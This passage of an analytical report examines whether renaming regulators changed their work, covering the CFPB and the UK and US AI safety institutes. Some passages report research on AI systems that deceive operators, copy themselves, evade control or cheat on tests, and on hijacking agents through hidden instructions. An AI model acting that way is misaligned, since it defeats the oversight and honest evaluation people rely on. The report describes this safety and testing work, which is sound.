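The auditors asked regulators about growth rather than safety and did not check their answers, so the survey does not show whether any regulator inspected less often or approved something it would once have refused. The examples are mostly harmless to safety. The energy regulator, for instance, said the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission.

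The government had not monitored the duty closely enough to fill the gap. It had no definitive list of the regulators covered, and eight of those it thought were covered disagreed. When it asked regulators for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 replied. A regulator could therefore ignore the duty at little risk, which made decoupling easy.

Many safety regulators seem to have stayed cautious after the growth duty took effect. Nine years later, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee published *Time is money* (2026). Local Government Lawyer reported that the committee thought regulators were often risk averse because their main duties were to safety or consumers, and because they were "more likely to be blamed for failures than celebrated" for supporting investment. If so, the growth duty did little to change what regulators expected to happen to them after an accident.

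Ministers have since applied more pressure. A Treasury plan in March 2025 called for less risk-averse regulators and a 25% cut in businesses' administrative costs. The National Audit Office found that the government had not asked departments how much risk they would accept in return. The 25% target does exclude building safety rules, because of commitments made after Grenfell. In June 2026 another parliamentary committee found there was still no "robust plan" for reaching the target, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

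### The bureau that "doesn't exist"

Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect people who borrow money or use other financial services. It tries to prevent financial rather than physical harm, but like a safety regulator it inspects companies and acts against those that break the rules. When its first director, Richard Cordray, resigned in November 2017, President Trump made Mick Mulvaney, the White House budget director and a longstanding critic of the bureau, its acting head.

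Mulvaney soon rewrote the mission statement, putting identifying and addressing outdated or unduly burdensome regulations ahead of enforcing the law. In March 2018 the bureau adopted a seal with the name "Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection". That was the name in the 2010 law, as the Washington Examiner's *Mick Mulvaney quietly changes the CFPB's name* noted, though the bureau had called itself the CFPB since it opened. Mulvaney told a bankers' association that the CFPB "doesn't exist" and called the change a "good, small way" to signal that the bureau would follow its statute, according to Morrison Foerster's *Financial Services Report*. The 2010 law also listed reducing outdated regulation among the bureau's objectives, so neither the new name nor the new mission required amending it.

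The name change would have been an expensive way to send a small signal. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited reports of an internal analysis that put the bureau's own costs at $9 million to $19 million. Banks, lenders and other supervised companies might have had to spend about $300 million, largely on updating forms and computer systems, even though the bureau's head wanted to reduce the burden on them.

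Kathy Kraninger, who succeeded Mulvaney in December 2018, dropped the plan in her first week. She told staff, "I care much more about what we do than what we are called", in an email quoted in Government Executive's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Director Restores Agency's Name* (2018). The bureau kept the statutory name for legal filings and legally required reports and used the familiar one for almost everything else, as the law firm Orrick (2018) explained.

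### Did enforcement follow the name or the leader?

Christopher Peterson, a law professor who worked for an advocacy group, produced the most detailed early count of the bureau's enforcement, published in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Law Enforcement Plummets Under Trump Administration* (2019). According to Public Citizen's *Dormant*, he classified every public action from the bureau's creation to the end of Kraninger's first three months. The number of cases had fallen by 80%, and the average compensation per case by 96%.

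| Period | Head of the bureau | Public name | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Cordray | CFPB | About 55 public actions, the peak |
| Late November 2017 to late March 2018 | Mulvaney | CFPB | No new public actions |
| 2018 as a whole | Mostly Mulvaney | New name on the seal, old name on the website | About 11 public actions |
| 2019 | Kraninger | CFPB | About 20 public actions |
| 2020 | Kraninger | CFPB | Nearly 50 public actions |
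| February 2025 to July 2026 | Mostly Russell Vought | CFPB | 23 pending actions dismissed |

The new name could not have caused the initial fall, because enforcement stopped when Mulvaney arrived, four months before the new seal. The mission statement is harder to rule out, because Mulvaney changed it within weeks of taking over. But he also froze hiring, asked for no new money for one quarter and took enforcement powers away from the office that dealt with discrimination in lending. RegReport's *Asserting leadership (and picking battles), new consumer bureau director unplugs name change* (2018) noted that House Democrats complained about weaker supervision of lenders to military families. Any of these decisions could have reduced enforcement even if the mission statement had stayed the same.

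The recovery is more ambiguous, because it began after Kraninger restored the old name. But if the name had caused it, enforcement should have risen quickly, and Peterson found it was still low in Kraninger's first three months. The largest rise came in 2020, more than a year later. Kraninger's approach also differed from Mulvaney's, and investigations can take a year or more to produce a public case.

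That delay also makes annual counts a rough measure of priority. They give a minor settlement the same weight as the bureau's $1 billion penalty against Wells Fargo in April 2018. The counts also change for reasons unrelated to a leader's attitude. Enforcement slowed under Rohit Chopra, an active regulator appointed by President Biden, while the Supreme Court was considering a challenge to the bureau's funding, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Enforcement Actions Grind to a Halt as Supreme Court Looms*.

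A much sharper retreat came in 2025 under the old name. That February, Russell Vought, another White House budget director serving as acting head, ordered staff to stop work. Before then, the bureau had dropped only one pending enforcement action in about 14 years, its former enforcement chief told WTOP (*Trump's CFPB Has Dropped More Than 20 Cases*, 2025). By July 2026 it had permanently dismissed 23, according to *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), a memo from Protect Borrowers, the Consumer Federation of America and the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund. These groups strongly oppose Vought's policies, but dismissals appear in court records, so they are easier to verify than a general decline in effort.

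## The UK institute after "safety" became "security"

The UK institute has no statute, unlike the CFPB, which kept the same one through every change of name and leader. The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers set its mandate by announcement. They announced one mandate in November 2023 and another, with the new name, on 14 February 2025. The second ruled out work on bias, but the institute has since grown and expanded its research on AI systems that might escape human control.

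### The remit of 2023

In 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, to Parliament. The document gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to test advanced systems, do research on making them safer and share what it learned. It would not regulate companies or certify any system as safe.

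Ministers expected the first tests to cover four areas. One was misuse, such as help with cybercrime or chemical weapons. Another was "societal impacts", which included manipulation, psychological harm, loss of privacy, damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The third was how well companies' safeguards resisted attack. The last was loss of control, meaning a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

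The paper put both AI safety and AI security in scope. It defined safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt them or steal from them. Under those definitions, a body devoted only to security would have guarded models against theft but would not have worked on biological weapons. By 2025 the government was using "security" mainly to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI, so the new name was a poor guide to what the institute would do.

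### What the government announced in 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release listed the risks the name was meant to reflect, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and would study AI-made images of child abuse as one of its first subjects. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

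Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, and on 24 February he described its exclusion of bias in two ways. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, he wrote that the institute "will not focus on" such issues, which sounds like a decision. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work "doesn't centre on" bias. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said its focus had been on security from the start.

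The founding paper doesn't fully support them, because it listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things to test. It did not list freedom of speech, so ruling that out removed nothing the institute had planned. The defence partnership was also a smaller change than it looked. The 2023 paper had committed the institute to drawing on defence and national security experts, and Kyle's letter described the institute's collaboration with the defence laboratory as already under way.

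Critics objected to different parts of the announcement. One critic, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias, and asked who would now study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of large technology companies, did not mention bias in its statement. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, was worried about the defence partnership, which suggested that Britain was preparing to use the most advanced models in its armed forces. Khlaaf argued that these models are vulnerable to cyberattack, that adversaries could extract sensitive data from them, and that their testers should be insulated from partnerships with industry.

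Khlaaf's last point applied to the institute well before its name changed, because the institute had always depended on companies to share their models. But the press release also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, one of those companies, on using AI in public services. A separate unit in the department negotiated that agreement. Neither the exclusion of bias nor the defence partnership depended on the new name.

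### Money, staff and leaders

Most of the marks of priority can help test Kyle's promise, but the institute makes few of its hard choices in public. Its access to unreleased models is a more useful measure than those choices, because that access depends on whether companies and their governments are willing to cooperate.

The institute has kept its budget. In 2023 ministers promised to maintain annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute still needed it. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year. The £100 million often quoted from 2023 was an initial investment in the taskforce that became the institute, not a yearly budget, so the lower figure is not evidence of a cut.

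In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, without specifying the period it would cover, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money was part of a package that included £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence schemes, as AI-assisted attacks were rising. A government worried about these threats would probably have given the institute more money under either name.

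Staff numbers rose as well. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By June 2026 it had more than 100. This growth began before the renaming and is what one would expect of a new body with a secure budget. The rising total could also hide some departures, and Besley and Ghatak's theory suggests that researchers who joined to study discrimination would be the most likely to leave.

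Many of the senior people stayed. Hogarth has been chair throughout. The institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, in early 2024 to lead its work on societal impacts, and he was still its research director in June 2026. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had done AI research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The top management post has changed hands more often. In June 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair at the end of September and gave up her full-time post for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Beaumont's background suits the institute's new name, but the people choosing the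 research still came mostly from AI companies and universities.

### The research agenda of May 2025

The clearest way to compare the old and new mandates is to set the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* beside the founding paper and the February 2024 testing plan. *Our Research Agenda* appeared on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the renaming. The testing plan covered misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards, according to techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies.

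| Planned in 2023 | Research in the 2025 agenda | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology) and criminal misuse | Crime became a field of its own |
| Societal impacts | Human influence and societal resilience | Bias, discrimination and privacy are not among the fields, while jobs and infrastructure are covered |
| Safeguards | Safeguard analysis | Little change |
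| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, control and alignment | Much more detailed plans |

Loss of control was a large part of the institute's agenda, so the institute did not limit itself to "security" in the literal sense. Its autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, and planned further tests of whether models would try to escape human control. The institute also still used the word "safety", describing itself as the largest government team in the world working on "AI safety and security research".

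The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, published a day after the agenda, was blunter. The team, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, wrote that it was working on the problem of AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action outside human control, and that no known technical remedy would be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

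An agenda published so soon after a renaming mostly reflects staff and projects already in place. It shows that the institute did not abandon this work at once, but the new name could still have led to funding cuts later. The government's funding choices in the following year are therefore better evidence.

### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. It began with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors would also consider funding companies trying to turn alignment research into products.

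The fund's purpose is to find ways to keep AI systems under human control as they become more capable. Applicants had to address at least one of two questions set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and the second is how to design systems that do not try. The institute defined dangerous actions as those that pose risks to "our collective security". Researchers had been calling much the same problem AI safety for years, and the institute described it in words that suit its new name.

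By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase, and Microsoft and others also joined. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average works out at roughly £450,000.

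| Type of funder | At the launch in July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | The UK institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services and Anthropic | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Research organisations, philanthropies and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy |

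This is strong evidence that research on loss of control survived the renaming. The institute created the fund five months after the minister, Kyle, took "safety" out of its name. At the launch, he said alignment had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one", but in February he had described its priorities mainly as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Both descriptions were partly true, and he seems to have chosen the one that suited each occasion.

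The British government committed less than the full £27 million, because much of it came from others. Two of the companies that paid, OpenAI and Anthropic, also give the institute their models to test. Khlaaf had warned about this sort of closeness to industry, although the grants go to outside researchers and an advisory board led by academics guides the fund. A company may prefer to fund research on controlling future systems rather than face awkward findings about the system it is about to sell.

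The fund's future is also less certain than its growth suggests. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants that summer. By August the AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The delay came long after the renaming and doesn't necessarily mean interest had faded, but a single round of grants is a weaker commitment than a permanent budget.

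### What the institute published in 2026

The institute also continued its own research on models acting against human intentions. By June 2026 its listed research areas included alignment, control and autonomy, alongside cyber misuse and safeguards. Under autonomy, it was studying whether AI systems could do their own AI research, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. It was also still working on how people can oversee such systems. The list did not include criminal misuse, the subject of the one team that ministers created alongside the new name. That omission probably means little, because the list also left out chemistry and biology, and the institute presented it only as examples.

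Some of its other publications fit the new name more closely. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute featured a comparison of open and closed AI models on cyber tasks. It found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Kyle had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and this study did so, naming the models.

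The institute has said its work is too sensitive for it to disclose all its methods, and its 2025 agenda gave no details about dual-use science. So although outsiders can see that work on loss of control continued, they cannot tell what share of staff time it took before and after the renaming.

The institute's most prominent document of 2026 was a letter about loss of control, which its two directors sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and committee member Liam Byrne published a transcript of the exchange (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). According to the transcript, the directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee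 and control them". They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the same afternoon and announced he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also wanted an international agreement on AI safety while Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). So a body named for security was advising the prime minister about the central problem of AI safety, and he was repeating its advice in public. Nobody was hiding the work, so this was hardly the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

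### Access to unreleased models

The institute has never had a legal right to see a model before its release. In 2023 it relied on a pledge by leading AI companies to give priority access to the taskforce it replaced. It was testing unreleased models by early 2024 and still was in June 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

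The arrangement broke down briefly in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

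The White House reversed its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The interruption came 19 months after the renaming and had an obvious cause in Washington, so the name is unlikely to have played a part. But it does show how little the new name could guarantee, since an ally held back models on security grounds even though the institute had "security" in its title and close ties to British intelligence.

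### What became of bias and wider social harm

Kyle wrote in his letter that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination in AI, and the department's work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems can be trusted). He presented both as existing work and did not promise them any of the institute's money or staff.

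In October 2025 another minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, under laws that include equality legislation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A regulator can act against an employer whose recruitment software discriminates against women, but the plan in the founding paper was to test general-purpose models for bias before thousands of companies built products on them. Neither Kyle nor Lloyd said who would do that testing instead.

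Other research on social harm continued, and some of it grew. The 2025 agenda included a team on human influence, which studies whether AI systems can manipulate people or draw them into one-sided emotional bonds. The team planned to test whether asking an AI model for advice about health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. By October 2026, the journal *Science* had published the institute's large experiments on how AI models persuade people.

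A second team, on societal resilience, was to track what happens as AI spreads through the economy. Its subjects included people relying too much on AI, job losses, and markets becoming unstable when many AI agents interact. The agenda described this work as new for 2025, but AISI (an abbreviation that fits both of the institute's names) had already mentioned societal resilience on a research page featuring work from September 2024. That work included a study of whether people want AI to behave more like a human.

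The critic who asked about jobs therefore got at least part of an answer within three months, and in October 2026 the government promised a further £10 million a year for work on how AI will change employment. Inequality and the environment, however, are not on the agenda's list of large-scale social risks. The institute kept the social questions it could present as threats to the whole country, such as mass manipulation and economic disruption, but lost those about whether AI treats some groups unfairly.

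### Three explanations for the new name

Kyle and Hogarth say the new name describes what the institute was already doing. This explanation fits its work on weapons and cyberattacks, which it had planned to study from the beginning. Critics were also complaining before the renaming that the first AI safety institutes neglected bias, which suggests that bias had not been a large part of the work. But the explanation fits poorly with the founding paper's plans for bias, and "security" is an odd name for the work of a body that spends so much effort on systems that go wrong by themselves.

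Others thought the government had narrowed the institute's remit, as GovInsider argued at the time in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. They were right about bias, at least on paper, though the institute may mainly have lost work it would have started later. The narrower mandate may still matter. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British companies become trusted testers of AI, but they think this would go beyond its remit as a security research body and need a political decision.

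Such a decision is easy to make, though. In November 2026 Burnham's government gave the institute the job of publishing proposals for international standards, and offered its expertise to other countries. It did both without renaming the institute or passing a new law. If the 2025 mandate stops the institute from testing for bias, that is because no minister has wanted to change it.

The third possibility is that the new name protected the institute's work. Three days before the announcement, American vice-president JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The British government needed American companies' models, so it had good reason to avoid the word "safety" that week and to rule out work on bias and speech, which Vance's party associated with censorship. Under the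 new name, staff could present research on loss of control as national security work, as they did in the Alignment Project.

This is plausible but the hardest of the three to support. The institute's growth doesn't prove it, because a body called the AI Safety Institute might have grown just as quickly once AI-assisted attacks became common. The name did not prevent the interruption in September 2026. By that November the prime minister was speaking openly of AI safety, so the word was still usable in British politics. If the name helped, it probably helped most in 2025, when the government was deciding how much to spend and the Trump administration was new.

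The first two explanations can both be true of different parts of the institute. The evidence suggests that the new name had little effect on work on misuse and loss of control. The sentence about bias in the new mandate ruled out work that ministers had once promised, and the new name may have made that sentence easier to justify.

Better evidence could test each explanation. If the institute ran no bias tests on models in 2024, the new mandate mostly described existing practice. If it ran some and then stopped, or moved the researchers to other teams, the mandate narrowed the work. Drafts of the announcement or letters between officials might show whether anybody chose "security" to please Washington or the Treasury. The department could settle much of the question without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the subjects it tested each model on in 2024 and 2025.

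## The US center under three names

The UK institute's American counterpart has changed its name twice. The first time, in June 2025, its mandate changed on the same day, so either change could explain what followed. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, left the mandate almost unchanged, so it is closer to a test of the name alone, but it happened only about two months ago.

### From "safety" to "standards and innovation"

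The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to help carry out an AI order that President Biden had signed the month before, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarises the institute's fullest early statement of its mission, from May 2024. The mission rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Raimondo said, "Safety fosters innovation".

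Her successor, Howard Lutnick, announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name.

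| Subject | Founding strategy, May 2024 | Commerce statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Risks to test for | "Potential and emerging" risks | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI | Not among the stated goals | Assess adversaries' systems and the state of international competition |
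| Partners | Industry, civil society, universities and allied governments | Industry, and defence, energy, security and intelligence agencies |
| Role abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign rules and secure American dominance of standards |

Both texts assign the staff much of the same practical work: testing advanced models, cooperating with companies that volunteer and writing guidelines. The most important change of wording is probably from "potential and emerging" risks to "demonstrable" ones. Testers can demonstrate today that a model helps with cyberattacks, but they can seldom demonstrate in advance that a future model would escape its operators' control. A strict reading of the new mandate would therefore exclude much long-term safety research. But Lutnick's examples follow the words "such as", so officials had some room to study other risks.

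Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, judged from the center's list of tasks that its core mission continued. In the statement that MacKenzie published, he pointed to its focus on security vulnerabilities and on testing both American and foreign models. He thought the remaining problem was whether lawmakers would give the center enough money and authority.

Paulo Carvão, a Harvard fellow and former IBM executive, focused more on the purpose behind the tasks. The day after the announcement, he wrote that the government had confirmed its commitment to standards but moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation (Carvão, 2025). He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since the center was to uphold national security standards that would not limit companies.

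A month later Carvão was more critical. He, Yashiro and Jeloka argued that security work is easier to measure but potentially narrow, whereas "safety" implies a broader commitment to minimising harm. They also noted that OpenAI had asked the government in March 2025 to make the institute a single "front door" for companies. The new mandate's "primary point of contact" closely resembles this request. They saw it as putting speed ahead of scrutiny, though a single contact could also help government testers get hold of new models.

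The two sides were reading different parts of the same statement. Axios had suggested a better test a few days before the announcement, reporting that the resources the administration put into NIST would be a key indicator of its priorities. By then, NIST had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team.

### Tests and publications

NIST keeps a list of the center's publications that covers all three names.

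| Name | Assessments of particular models | Guidance and other research |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | New American models, tested with the UK institute before release | Draft guidelines on misuse, and experiments on hijacking AI agents |
| CAISI, from June 2025 | Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, with the UK institute, Kimi K3 | Statistical methods for tests, monitoring after release, and agents that cheat in tests |
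| CAISSI, from autumn 2026 | None that clearly dates from this period | Incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring the extra help that AI gives its users |

The center also assessed GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, but it may have done so shortly before the name changed.

The continuity is clearest in research on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as answering email with little supervision. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. In January 2025, while it was still the Safety Institute, the center published experiments on such attacks. Its staff had built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. Fixed tests often make a model look more secure than it is, so the staff later built a system that automatically searches for better attacks by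 changing the most successful ones and trying again.

By March 2026 the center was using that system to compare American and Chinese models, according to slides by NIST (2026). The research had continued under the new name, but it now also served as evidence in a competition between countries. The assessments of Chinese models likewise test for security flaws, which is ordinary safety work, and also help American companies persuade customers to avoid foreign products. Outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose determined what the center tested.

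The slides list five areas of focus for the center: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign conditions for adopting American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. These fit the 2025 name much better than the old one. But the slides also describe tests for dangerous abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology, which the Safety Institute had also carried out. The center had also published research on how agents cheat in tests to get higher scores, which can happen without an outside attacker and is a safety problem in the older sense.

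Cooperation with companies also grew. The Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST called them the first of their kind. By March 2026, the center's agreements with leading companies gave it access to models before and after release. They also waived the companies' usual terms of service so that the center's staff could try to break a model's safeguards. In return, the center shared its results in confidence.

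The center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI became public in May 2026. The Commerce Department then removed the section of its website that described them and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from the summer of 2026. The agreements may still be in effect. NIST's publication list doesn't include them, so it is an incomplete record of the center's work.

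### Influence on decisions about models

The center seems to have had less influence than its tests might justify. In 2026 the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center had apparently tested one of the models days before it went offline, and the center's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found that these tests seemed to have little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders. The center also played a marginal role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

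Decisions like these are the best evidence of how much priority safety gets, and here they show more clearly that the center was weak than that it changed. No company or department was legally required to act on its findings, whatever the center was called. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities but credited the American center with none. Confidentiality may explain part of the difference, because the center's agreements allow it to report flaws to companies privately.

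Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports work on AI risk, so the publication's call for a stronger center is not surprising. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that testing had continued, which is consistent with what NIST published.

### Money and leaders

The center's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to an Associated Press article on ABC News. Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American figure, but it counted about $15 million for the American center in 2026. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. The two comparisons are compatible, since both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

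The loan is a modest sign that the government had not given up on the center. The center's small regular budget was already a problem when its name included "safety".

The center's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Observers partly blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and left in July, after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of the center's parent agency, NIST, then became acting head as well and still held both posts in November.

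Accounts of Fall's departure differ slightly. The Associated Press reported that he resigned. Representative Ro Khanna wrote the same in a letter to Lutnick that August, but also cited reports that the White House had ousted both men (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Either way, no one could have predicted from the center's name or mandate that two directors would leave within four months.

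Some senior technical staff stayed, including Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment work. He was still the center's head of AI safety in summer 2026, a year after it dropped "safety" from its name. One person's title is slight evidence about a whole agency, but it makes it harder to argue that the renaming drove safety specialists out.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the latest in a series of orders on the two subjects. The order required a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Models that exceed a threshold become "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security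 Agency (NSA) decides which ones qualify. Companies may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of a central task in testing AI models. These agencies had larger budgets and more political weight than the center. They had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the order did not mention the center.

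In the 2025 mandate, Lutnick had put the center in charge of "unclassified" evaluations, so the new process did not formally take anything away from it. In practice, though, the most serious findings about cyberattacks are also the most likely to be secret. One could reasonably see the order as a sign that the government was taking dangerous AI capabilities more seriously but trusting the center less. An account based only on the center would miss the increased concern about those capabilities.

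A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had reined in the center, including its public reports on models. The June order does not mention the center's publications, so the instruction to limit them must have come separately.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, supported the NSA's new role in a 26 June letter to two White House officials, but asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open findings help other researchers. He defended the center mostly in terms of its 2025 mandate, as a way to support American industry and check Chinese competitors.

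Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote on 13 August with a narrower complaint, that the center's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship. He asked Lutnick to explain this by 1 September, along with the loss of two directors and the removal of the testing agreements from the website.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed the center to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. The center had earlier done both for DeepSeek. Its 2025 mandate also includes assessing "malign foreign influence". So the center seems to have left out results that the administration had requested in writing, which is hard to reconcile with the view that official texts determine what it does. However, officials could easily defend the omission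 by citing the words "as appropriate".

### Had the center really stopped publishing?

The Associated Press's statement that the center had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad if taken literally. The center published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Wall Street Journal's report. In July, the center and the UK institute published preliminary findings that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. The assessment of GLM-5.3 came after that.

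All three are Chinese models, and assessing them embarrasses no American company. The simplest explanation is that the pause applied only to American models, but such a pause would have stopped very little and given Budd no reason to worry about reports on Chinese ones. The center had hardly been publishing assessments of American models anyway. Its previous report, on 1 May, was about DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NIST's list has no assessment devoted to a single American model dated after June 2025, though one item describes work with leading American developers.

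It seems more likely that officials stopped all such reports in June and then allowed some on Chinese models, perhaps without the findings on propaganda. Complaints from Congress may have contributed to the decision to allow them. Without the text of the instruction, nobody outside the government can be sure what it covered or how long it lasted.

The guidance is easier to explain because it is about how others can test AI systems and does not include the center's own findings, so a ban on model reports would not necessarily affect it. Some of it may also be newer than the Associated Press story. The draft on measuring the extra help that AI gives its users is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so NIST could well have released it in late November.

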